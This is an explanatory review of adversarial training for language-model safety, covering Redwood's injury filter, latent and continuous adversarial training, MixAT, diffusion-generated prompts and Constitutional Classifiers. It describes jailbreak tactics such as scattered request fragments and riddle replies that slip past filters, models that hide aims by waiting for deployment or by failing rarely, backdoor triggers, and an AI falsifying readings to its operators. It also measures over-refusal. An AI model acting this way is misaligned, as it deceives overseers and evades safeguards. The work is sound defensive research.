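| Source of training data | Labelled texts | Share with an injury |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories, selected to include more injuries | 166,210 | 10% |
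| Attacks written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| Tool-assisted rewrites | 4,904 | 62% |

After each round, the researchers trained a new filter on all the data collected so far. The final set had 166,210 examples, about 11% of which came from attacks.

The 5% limit for submitting an attack was much looser than the finished system's threshold of about 0.2%. A text that scored 3% counted as a successful attack during data collection, although the finished system would have blocked it. The looser limit produced more data, but the data may have been less representative of the failures that mattered.

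### Failure rates before and after training

To measure performance on ordinary text, Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 new sentences from the generator. Of these, 2,447 contained an injury.

The share of injuries a filter misses is not the failure rate of the whole system. Suppose a battle scene leads the generator to write an injury 19 times out of 20. The system then has to draw about 20 sentences before it finds a harmless one, and the filter can make a mistake on each of them. Let a(x) be the share of continuations of prompt x that the filter accepts. Then

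failure rate = E_x [ P(accepted and injurious | x) / a(x) ].

For the battle scene, a(x) is about 0.05, so a missed injury there counts 20 times. The third column of the table gives the resulting estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Training data | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Failures per 100,000 outputs | Harmless sentences blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 2 | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) | 25.5% |
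| Plus hand-written attacks | 3 | 4.9 (0 to 10.0) | 27.0% |
| Plus paraphrases | 2 | 3.4 (0 to 8.0) | 27.8% |
| Plus tool-assisted rewrites | 2 | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) | 24.5% |

Even without adversarial training, the filter, set to a strict threshold, cut the generator's failure rate by a factor of about 800. Adversarial training, which replaced a tenth of the data with attacks, made no measurable difference on ordinary text. Each filter missed only two or three injuries, too few to detect even a halving of the failure rate. But Ziegler and colleagues also compared the filters at looser thresholds, where each missed more injuries, and again saw no meaningful difference.

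The sentences used in that test probably covered a narrow range of injuries, because the team had mistakenly trained the generator mostly on fan fiction about one character, the teenage spy Alex Rider.

The filters did differ under attack. The next table shows the average number of minutes contractors needed to find a failure, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Filter trained on ordinary data | Filter after all three rounds |
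|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |
| With tools | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |

All the filters trained on the same number of labels, so this is a clear gain for worst-case data against attacks like those in the training set. The gain is small for a high-stakes setting, though, because someone using the tools to attack the final filter for eight hours would still find about 18 failures.

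The timings also support premise 3. At three failures per 100,000 outputs, a person would have to read about 33,000 random outputs to find one failure, which would take nearly 280 hours at 30 seconds each. A contractor with the tools needed 13 minutes to find one. The comparison is rough because contractors could write any ending, including sentences the generator would almost never produce.

Ziegler and colleagues then tried the attacks made against each filter on the other filters. The final filter resisted the attacks made against earlier filters, but the attacks that succeeded against it worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. This suggests that its remaining weaknesses were there from the start, and that training fixed some failures without causing many new ones.

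The successful attacks also became milder. One researcher rated ten texts per filter for how severe and how clear the injury was, without knowing which filter each text had got past. The worst of the ten for the first filter mentioned the loss of a hand, while the worst for the final filter only implied that a character's father had died some time before.

### An obvious injury at 0.10%

In September 2022, about four months after announcing the results, Redwood Research published a reassessment that called the tone of its first announcement too positive. Adversarial training had neither reduced the random failure rate nor eliminated highly egregious failures.

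A member of the team had used the rewriting tools to look for an obvious injury that the filter would miss, and found one in about 40 minutes. In the text, a man's eyes explode and he is said to have "died instantly" after snapping out a list of patrol vehicles, watercraft and secret movements. The filter gave the text a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough for the finished system to accept it. The ten texts in the earlier rating had become milder partly because of what the contractors were looking for, and they were weak evidence of what a different search would find.

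Redwood also reported that the filter had failed to fit its roughly 6,000 adversarial examples, about as many as people had written or rewritten. The filter rated more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted rewrites as less than 50% likely to contain an injury. Labelers had marked 79% of the rewrites in the training set as positive, probably including those marked "unsure", which the researchers treated as injuries in training.

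This seems to contradict the original paper, in which the filters missed very few injuries in held-out examples of the kinds they had trained on. The results differ because they use different thresholds. A text with a score of 1% is caught at a threshold of 0.18% but missed at 50%. Training had apparently raised the scores of these texts enough to get them blocked, but not enough for the filter to classify them as injuries.

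Redwood's explanation is that the models were too small to learn much from so few examples. The 99% figure is for held-out texts, so it doesn't show whether the filter failed to learn its training examples or learned them and failed to generalise. Either way, the filter seems to have learned little from the hard cases, so the project is a poor test of premise 4.

### Faint injuries

Redwood's first diagnosis concerns the instructions to the contractors. Write f(x) for the filter's score on a text x and s(x) for the severity of the injury in it. The contractors had to

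minimise f(x), provided that x contains an injury.

A search for egregious failures would instead

maximise s(x), provided that f(x) is below the threshold.

Suppose a contractor has found three texts that all count as injuries and score below the 5% limit. One hints at an old wound and scores 0.1%, one describes a bad fall and scores 1%, and one describes a killing and scores 4%. The hint is the best of the three under the actual instructions, but the killing would be the best in a search for egregious failures.

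This encouraged contractors to describe injuries indirectly. In an example from Surge AI, which supplied some of the contractors, instead of writing that a man was bleeding, a contractor could mention "the wine-colored wetness exiting his body". Redwood had set a minimum severity, but contractors had no reason to go beyond it. In a typical text from the last attack, one character tells another that she had "made it look so damned easy yesterday", which implies that the second character had slit someone's throat.

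The researchers noticed the problem during data collection and showed contractors how others had labelled their texts. The share of texts that labellers marked as clear injuries rose from 40% to 70%, but many of those were still borderline. In the final attack, a mix-up with the vendor removed the "unsure" option, so labellers had to call doubtful texts either injurious or harmless, and they called many of them injurious. The doubling in the time needed to find a failure therefore mostly concerns borderline failures.

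So the contractors produced the data that premise 1 requires, but the project's aim depended on premise 3. Thousands of borderline texts could help settle what counts as an implied injury, but that question is irrelevant to texts about exploding eyes.

The result is also weak evidence against the part of premise 4 that concerns easier cases. A person who can work out that a character slit someone's throat yesterday would notice a man's eyes exploding, but the filter missed it. The evidence is weak partly because the filter had barely learned the hard cases. The text, though easy for people, may also have been harder for the filter than any of the faint injuries, because someone had replaced its words one by one with whatever lowered this filter's score most.

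Ziegler told Filan he would have preferred to use two definitions of injury, a narrow one for counting failures in testing and a wider one for training the filter. The filter would then have learned to block borderline texts as a safety margin, but letting one through would not have counted as a failure in the test.

### Repeated tactics and telltale signs

Redwood's second diagnosis is that it updated the filter only once while collecting attacks with the final tools. Many contractors found a simple tactic and kept using it. Surge AI also reports that its workers would "double down" on a promising line of attack and explore variations of it. In the earlier experiments with human writers, retraining the model between rounds had forced people to find new tricks, but most old tricks kept working on Redwood's filter.

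This is a problem for premise 3 because contractors can find many failures of only a few kinds. If the 4,904 rewrites used 20 tactics equally often, the filter would train on about 245 examples of each tactic and none of any other. Contractors cannot provide the coverage that adversarial training needs by repeating a few tactics.

The third diagnosis is more troubling for the argument as a whole. Redwood Research suspects that much of the measured gain came from the filter recognising signs of the attacks themselves, such as the strange wording that the tools tend to produce. Strange wording predicted the label in the training data, where 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites contained an injury, compared with 10% of the ordinary texts. The hard examples, which should expose shortcuts according to Premise 2, may therefore have taught the filter a new one.

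The suspicion fits the other results well. With such a low threshold, scoring anything oddly worded slightly higher would be enough to block most attacks. Contractors would take longer to find a failure, ordinary text would be unaffected because it isn't oddly worded, and the attacks would still score far below 50%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the text about the exploding eyes is as oddly worded as any and still got through. Perhaps the filter had learned the habits of particular contractors. One way to test this would be to apply the same tools to harmless texts and see whether the filter blocks them more often than other harmless texts.

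As a remedy, Redwood proposes many small rounds of data collection and retraining. Once the filter blocks everything that looks like an attack, contractors have to write texts that look ordinary, and the filter can improve only by recognising injuries. This requires attackers who can still fool the filter as it improves. Redwood expects the same difficulty with far more advanced systems, which may learn to defend against specific attacks if those attacks are too weak to fool them. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) later found a related effect in models deliberately trained to behave badly when they saw a trigger. Adversarial training taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely instead of removing the bad behaviour.

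### Accidental and competent failures

Redwood does not accept that the project established a negative result, because poor choices in training could explain the outcome. In its view, the results mainly show that a team making many mistakes does not "easily" achieve robustness in a difficult setting, and they are little guide to what better execution on a more tractable task would achieve. This is a reasonable reading of a single project with small models. But the same limitations make the project equally weak support for the argument for worst-case training data, though it does provide evidence that a deliberate search finds failures quickly and that training makes similar attacks harder.

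Thomas, a co-author of the paper, later commented that Redwood's filter seemed substantially more robust than a sentiment classifier from Meta's Dynabench project, which also used human adversaries. This was an informal impression based on one other model. Redwood's filter may well have been good by the standards of the time, but the original goal was a system in which nobody could find a failure.

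Redwood's last criticism of the task is that the filter could let an injury through because it did not understand the story, which could happen even to a system with no bad intentions. A larger model would probably understand more and fail less, but that would reveal little about how to control what a capable system tries to do. The catastrophes Redwood worries about most, such as an AI breaking into the data centre that runs it and sending its operators false readings, require skill. A system can avoid such acts by not doing them, but to avoid every accidental injury in a story, it must understand every way injuries can occur. Christiano had drawn a similar distinction between benign and malign failures.

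To study competent failures, Redwood suggested counting only vividly described injuries as failures and training the generator itself instead of a separate filter. A weak generator would then almost never fail, because it could describe an injury vividly only by accident. A generator that failed regularly would have to have learned something about how people describe injuries, and could presumably use that to avoid describing them.

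If this is right, competent failures make part of premise 4 more plausible. A model that can deliberately write an injury probably already represents what an injury is, so it may be able to learn the rule "never do that", which would apply to later inputs as well as the training attacks. But it might instead learn "never do that when this looks like a test". In the interview with Filan, Ziegler described two ways a system with hidden aims could pass training. It could wait for a clear sign that its developers had deployed it, or misbehave at random, so rarely that it would probably not fail during training but would eventually fail in much wider use. Redwood's two measures, the time an attacker needs and the failure rate on ordinary text, correspond loosely to these strategies.

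Redwood's questions for further work included how far training on weak attacks protects against strong ones. Its own experiment offers some encouraging evidence. Attackers using the tools took longer to beat filters trained on hand-written attacks and paraphrases, but not yet on tool-assisted rewrites, than to beat the original filter. In image recognition, however, a network that Mądry and colleagues trained on a weak one-step attack had no resistance to a stronger attack. To get answers faster, Redwood turned to simpler tasks in which a program can detect failures, so each round of attacks doesn't have to wait for people to label the results.

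## Attempts to repair the method for language models

Researchers have since tried to close gaps like those Redwood's contractors left. Some search for changes to numbers inside the model that cause the failure, rather than for text that does. Others use language models to generate far more varied prompts than a team of contractors would write.

### Describing an input instead of writing it

Evan Hubinger's 2019 essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* considers failures that nobody could trigger during training. For example, a model with hidden aims could behave well until its input contained the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number published as a challenge. Nobody has made those factors public. The model could check them with one multiplication, but no adversary can produce them, so adversarial training would never find the failure. If somebody later published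 the factors, they could appear in the model's input during deployment.

Christiano's remedy, which the essay develops, asks the adversary only for a description, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The essay calls this a pseudo-input. An overseer judges whether the model would misbehave on an input that fits the description, and training penalises the model accordingly. Some descriptions are unfair, because any model would fail on "inputs that would make this model want to kill everyone". Hubinger therefore suggested weighting each description by how likely it is to come up:

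penalty ≈ P(a deployment input fits the description) × P(the model behaves unacceptably on it, given that it fits).

If the factors have a 1% chance of appearing and the model would then misbehave half the time, the penalty is 0.005. A description that no real input will fit adds almost nothing to the penalty.

The overseer has to estimate the second probability without running the model, since nobody can write the input. According to the essay, this will probably depend heavily on tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, and on whether a deceptive model could fool them.

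### Perturbing embeddings and activations

Later experiments relaxed the search more simply, by changing the numbers a language model computes from the text instead of the text itself. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and each layer then computes new numbers, called activations. Both can change by tiny amounts, so projected gradient descent works on them as it did on pixels.

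In the earlier example with one number per word, an attacker who may move the embedding by up to 0.3 can go from the current word at 0.2 to the peak in the loss at 0.5. No word has that embedding, so no user could type the attack, but a model that behaves well at the peak also behaves well everywhere else within 0.3 of the current word. The attacker still can't reach a word at 2.0, where the loss could be higher.

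Developers can write down the set of allowed changes to a text's embeddings, which they could not do for the set of all wordings. But this set contains many points that correspond to no text, and it leaves out most texts with the same meaning. A translation, for example, usually has a different number of tokens from the original, so no change to the original's embeddings can produce it.

Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) perturbed embeddings, a method called continuous adversarial training. Casper and colleagues (2024) perturbed activations, which is called latent adversarial training. Their attacker pushed the model away from the desired answer in any direction. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead had the attacker look for changes that made a particular harmful answer more likely.

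The training loss in this line of work usually has three parts. If x̂ is the perturbed harmful request, training lowers

log P(harmful answer | x̂) − log P(refusal | x̂) − log P(good answer | ordinary prompt).

Suppose that, under an attack, the model gives the harmful answer a probability of 20% and the refusal 50%. The first two terms add up to −0.9. If training changes the probabilities to 2% and 90%, they add up to −3.8. The first term has no lower limit, so a model could keep reducing its loss by making the harmful answer ever less likely, at the expense of everything else. The third term counteracts this. Some versions replace it with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on ordinary text.

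The first two terms cover only harmful prompts and reward refusing all of them. Only the third term gives the model any reason to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous, and only if the ordinary data contains such questions. Over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) is therefore a predictable side effect.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the idea on Llama models by perturbing activations at four layers, only at the positions of the prompt, with a separate limit on the perturbation at each layer. The table shows attack success rates in percent for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Both retrained models were trained on harmful requests paired with harmful answers and refusals, but only one was also trained with perturbed embeddings and activations.

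| What the attack tested | Original model | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording by another model | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| An answer that the attacker has already begun | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| An added string of optimised tokens | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Such a string after many examples | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Searching for the worst perturbation improved on training with plain harmful requests, but took nine times as much computation. On Llama 2, the method did about as well as or better than adversarial training on text strings, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network. Training against attackers without a target gave comparable protection against some attacks and much worse protection against others. The researchers could still find prompts by hand that got past the retrained Llama 3.

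They also report that latent perturbations helped to remove backdoors (harmful behaviours that someone has planted behind a secret trigger) without knowledge of the trigger. This is the closest experimental counterpart to the RSA-2048 problem. If a model's activations represent the fact that the trigger has appeared, the search might produce that state without finding the trigger. However, a planted backdoor is only a stand-in for a trigger that a model has adopted on its own, and the search may be too limited to reach the relevant state.

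### Rewording first, then perturbing

Embedding perturbations stay close to the original request, and rewordings can take the search further away. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, combined them. Their method picks one of 40 persuasion strategies, has a language model rephrase the harmful request accordingly, and perturbs the embeddings of the result. Its perturbation set is

N(x) = { x′ + δ : x′ ∈ R(x), ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε },

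where R(x) contains the rewordings of request x and δ is the change to the embeddings. By default, half the training batches start from rewordings and half from the plain request.

Dékány and colleagues tested each model on 40 harmful requests with seven kinds of attack and counted a request as broken if any attack succeeded, which is stricter than measuring the success rate of a single attack. They also measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that overcautious models tend to refuse. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B in percent.

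| What the training varied | Requests that some attack broke | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| Embeddings of the plain request | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| Wording only | 70.0 | 84.4 |
| Wording or embeddings, in separate batches | 37.5 | 32.8 |
| Wording and embeddings together (MixAT) | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| MixAT plus some optimised token strings | 15.0 | 47.6 |

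Training on rewordings alone or embedding changes alone did little, because each left the model vulnerable to the other kind of attack. The test used only 40 requests, so the ten-point difference between the last two rows is four requests. The pattern also held for Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, where at least one attack succeeded on 82.5% of requests after continuous training and on 7.5% after MixAT.

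Training also worked better when the attacks targeted the current version of the model. When Dékány and colleagues generated all the training attacks in advance against the original Llama model, at least one attack succeeded on 52.5% of requests, instead of 25%. Wallace and colleagues similarly found that writers produce better data against an updated model.

The last column of the table shows refusals of harmless requests, a problem that Sheshadri and colleagues' own tests had mostly missed. Their retrained Llama 3 still complied with 99.8% of the harmless requests they had written for the purpose. When Dékány and colleagues tested the public version, it answered only 63.6% of XSTest. They also trained the same model with the published code but could not reproduce its robustness. Attacks succeeded on 67.5% of requests to their copies, compared with 40% for the public version, though the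 copies answered more of XSTest.

### A sampling error and a search error

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) argued that most of these methods had addressed the wrong part of the problem. Models that resisted elaborate attacks still answered harmful requests rephrased in the past tense or translated into another language.

They start from the min-max objective used for images. Let ℓ(x, y) be the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause on prompt x, where y is a harmful answer. The goal is a low population robust risk,

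R_pop = E_{(x,y)∼q} [ ℓ(x, y) ],

where q is the natural distribution of prompts that lead to harmful answers. A developer has only n examples and minimises their average, R_emp. The search for perturbations may also fall short of the true maximum and find only a lower average loss, R_found. The total shortfall is then

R_pop − R_found = (R_pop − R_emp) + (R_emp − R_found).

The first bracket is the error from a poor sample of prompts, and the second is the error from a weak search. If R_pop is 1.0, R_emp is 0.4 and R_found is 0.3, a perfect search would close only 0.1 of the 0.7 gap. Hu and colleagues think the sampling error is large because natural language is too diverse for a small dataset to cover, and because robust learning needs many examples, as Schmidt and colleagues had shown for images.

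To get a better sample, they work backwards from harmful answers to prompts that might produce them. An ordinary language model predicts an answer from a prompt. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing text in any position, so it can take a fixed answer and fill in the prompt. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a harmful answer for each of 100 behaviours in an existing dataset.
2. Have a diffusion model generate 1,000 prompts for each answer.
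3. Give every prompt to the model under training and have an automatic grader score how harmful its reply is.
4. Keep the 16 prompts per behaviour that got the most harmful replies, for 1,600 in total.
5. Run continuous adversarial training on these prompts, using the loss described above with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

Because of steps 3 and 4, the prompts are examples of this particular model's failures, but they come from a much more varied pool than human attackers had provided. By one measure, the generated prompts were less similar to each other than prompts from two standard attacks. They also worked on other models more often, which suggests that they exploit weaknesses common to language models rather than the quirks of one model.

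### The bound and its assumption

Hu and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Write p(x | y) for the diffusion model's distribution of prompts given an answer, and R_diff for the robust risk when prompts come from p instead of the true distribution. Total variation, or TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of prompts. If the loss always lies between −M and M, and

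E_y [ TV( q(· | y), p(· | y) ) ] ≤ ε,

then |R_pop − R_diff| ≤ 2Mε.

For any one answer, replacing the true distribution of prompts with the diffusion model's changes the average loss by at most 2M times the TV distance between the two distributions. Averaging over answers proves the bound. If M is 5 and ε is 0.05, the two risks differ by at most 0.5.

The theorem is informative only if ε is well below 1, because both risks lie between −M and M and can never differ by more than 2M anyway. Hu and colleagues never estimate ε, which would require the true distribution of prompts, and the developer does not know that distribution.

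The theorem also assumes that training prompts come straight from the diffusion model, but the experiments kept only 16 of every 1,000. The total variation distance between a uniform draw from all 1,000 and a uniform draw from the selected 16 is 1 − 16/1000 = 0.984, close to the maximum of 1. The selection may well be a good idea, but it takes the training data outside the range where the bound is useful.

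Even with a small ε, the diffusion model could miss prompts that matter for safety. Suppose a certain kind of prompt makes up one in 10,000 of those that lead to a harmful answer. The model could omit that kind entirely and add only 0.0001 to the TV distance. The bound limits an average over natural prompts, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who sends the rare kind every time.

### What varied prompts changed

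Hu and colleagues tested the models on 100 harmful behaviours from a different benchmark. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B in percent. The "diffusion prompts" attack uses the same technique that produced their training data, and "random edits" randomly changes spelling, capitals and word order. The "any attack" column covers five attacks, including two not shown.

| Training | Diffusion prompts | Random edits | Optimised token strings | Any attack | XSTest answered |
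|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 99 | 39 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Continuous | 88 | 0 | 4 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Latent | 94 | 0 | 9 | 94 | 44.4 |
| MixAT plus token strings | 77 | 2 | 4 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Varied prompts, no perturbations | 23 | 88 | 20 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Varied prompts and perturbations | 32 | 0 | 8 | 36 | 46.4 |

With both parts of the method, at least one attack succeeded on 36% of the behaviours, compared with 77% for the next best method. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the largest model trained, the figures were 18% and 75%.

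Training on varied prompts without the worst-case step left 88% of behaviours open to at least one attack, mostly random edits. Training with perturbations but without varied prompts also left 88% open, because of the diffusion prompts. This is good evidence that the two sources of error are separate and that reducing one does little to reduce the other.

The comparison with MixAT is less decisive than it looks from the 36% and 77% figures, because the diffusion attack accounts for all of MixAT's 77%. On the other four attacks combined, MixAT broke on between 4% and 10% of behaviours, and Hu and colleagues' model on between 8% and 18%. Each method did best against attacks similar to its own training data, much like the two filters in Dinan and colleagues' experiment. The case for the new method is still strong, since it reduced a serious weakness with little loss elsewhere, but a fairer test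 would use an attack that neither team had trained on.

The same table provides an independent check on MixAT. Dékány and colleagues had reported a 2.5% success rate for optimised token strings against this model, and Hu and colleagues found 4%. The earlier result therefore held up for a familiar attack, but a new attack raised the overall success rate from 15% to 77%.

In one of two smaller experiments on the training prompts, the success rate of the diffusion attack fell from 54% to 22% when the number of prompts per behaviour rose from 1 to 16, though the main comparison gives 32% for the same attack with 16 prompts. Training on more varied prompts for each behaviour clearly helped, at least against prompts from the same kind of generator.

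Hu and colleagues also trained one model on the 16 most effective of each 1,000 prompts and another on the 16 least effective. When both complied equally often with harmless requests, the first resisted 78% of attacks and the second 39%. Even a model trained on a single effective prompt per behaviour resisted 46%. This is one of the few comparisons on a chatbot that drew equal numbers of harder and easier examples from the same source, and it favours failure examples. But it does not show that they beat random ones, because the 16 least effective prompts may have included many that were garbled or did not really ask for anything harmful. A random 16 might have done much better.

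Llama's compliance on XSTest fell from 0.660 to 0.464, so about 49 more of the 250 harmless requests went unanswered. Continuous training alone caused the same fall, so the varied prompts did not reduce Llama's compliance further. They did reduce Qwen's, which fell from 0.748 to 0.544 with continuous training alone and to 0.464 with the full method. (The two teams' XSTest figures are not comparable, since the untrained Llama scored 98% in one and 66% in the other.) Hu and colleagues could recover most of Llama's lost compliance by changing the training settings, but the model was then only about as robust to the diffusion attack as models trained with the earlier methods.

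### Filters trained from written rules

Anthropic tried to get coverage by generating training data from a written description of what a filter should block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the harmful kinds include acquiring and producing restricted chemicals, while the harmless kinds range from school chemistry to making a sandwich. A language model writes prompts and replies for every item. Other programs then translate and paraphrase them and apply known attack styles, alone and in combination. Anthropic trains one filter on the prompts and another on the replies, and the reply filter can stop an answer partway through.

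People decide which subjects the data covers, and models supply the wordings. If a developer notices a missing subject, it can add a line to the constitution and generate new data. The filters cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a field narrow enough to define in advance.

Anthropic tested an early version by inviting 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and offering rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 people took an active part, together spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. But the early version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, which made it unusable as a product.

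A later version was much more practical. It cut the success rate of automatically generated attacks about chemical weapons from 86% to under 5%, including kinds of attack left out of its training data. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. However, the people in the bounty programme had attacked a different version.

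An average over all traffic also hides how much more often the filters would block a chemist than most other users. The later filters wrongly blocked 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general knowledge test and 26% of those from a much harder graduate-level test. Larger filters made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, so Sharma and colleagues attribute the mistakes mainly to limited understanding of the subject.

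In preliminary experiments, they had fine-tuned chatbots on testers' successful attacks, but the results did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from prose to code. They give no figures. Premise 4 requires this kind of generalisation, and its failure was one reason they turned to filters.

They also tried generating harmless examples with automated attacks, but dropped these from the later version because the examples were so close to the harmful categories that they made the labels noisy. In contrast, adding plainly harmless examples from the harmless list improved detection of attacks by over 40%. To see how, suppose a filter may block at most one harmless message in 1,000. If it gives chemistry homework scores of up to 0.6, the threshold has to be about 0.6, and an attack that scores 0.5 gets through. If training on homework brings those scores down to 0.2, the developer can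 lower the threshold and catch the attack.

### The second generation

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe how attackers got past the earlier design. Some split a request into pieces and scattered them through a long harmless text. Others had the model reply in riddles or code words, which looked innocent to a filter that saw only the reply. As with the earlier advice about tablets, the reply alone was not enough to determine the label, so the new filter reads each reply along with its prompt.

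Running a large filter on every conversation takes a lot of compute, so a linear probe, which needs less, checks each conversation first. The probe computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations and sends suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate filter. The final score combines the probe's score with the filter's. The probe uses activations to detect harm and leaves the model unchanged, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues used them to make the training harder.

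Testers tried to get the model to answer eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
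| Prompt and reply together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small filter, then large filter | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then filter | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model much larger than those in the adversarial training experiments. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking it, and nobody got the model to answer all eight questions at that level of detail. The system's refusal rate was 0.05% over a month of real traffic, far below the 0.38 points reported a year earlier. But the earlier design's rate was only 0.073% in the new comparison, so most of the improvement did not come from the new design.

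The fall in vulnerabilities is less certain than the fall in cost. If attempts were independent, 198,000 of them at the earlier design's rate would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. But attempts are not independent, because a tester who finds a promising approach keeps using it. The testers, the questions and the guarded models also changed between some of the trials.

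The refusal rates cannot be compared directly with the XSTest scores either, because XSTest consists entirely of requests that chatbots are prone to refuse by mistake, while nearly all ordinary traffic has nothing to do with weapons. The filters also target only weapons, so preventing every other kind of harm depends on the chatbot's own training.

Paid participants in the bounty programme made 569,000 attempts on the third system in the table and found no universal jailbreaks. Expert testers outside the programme found some, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.
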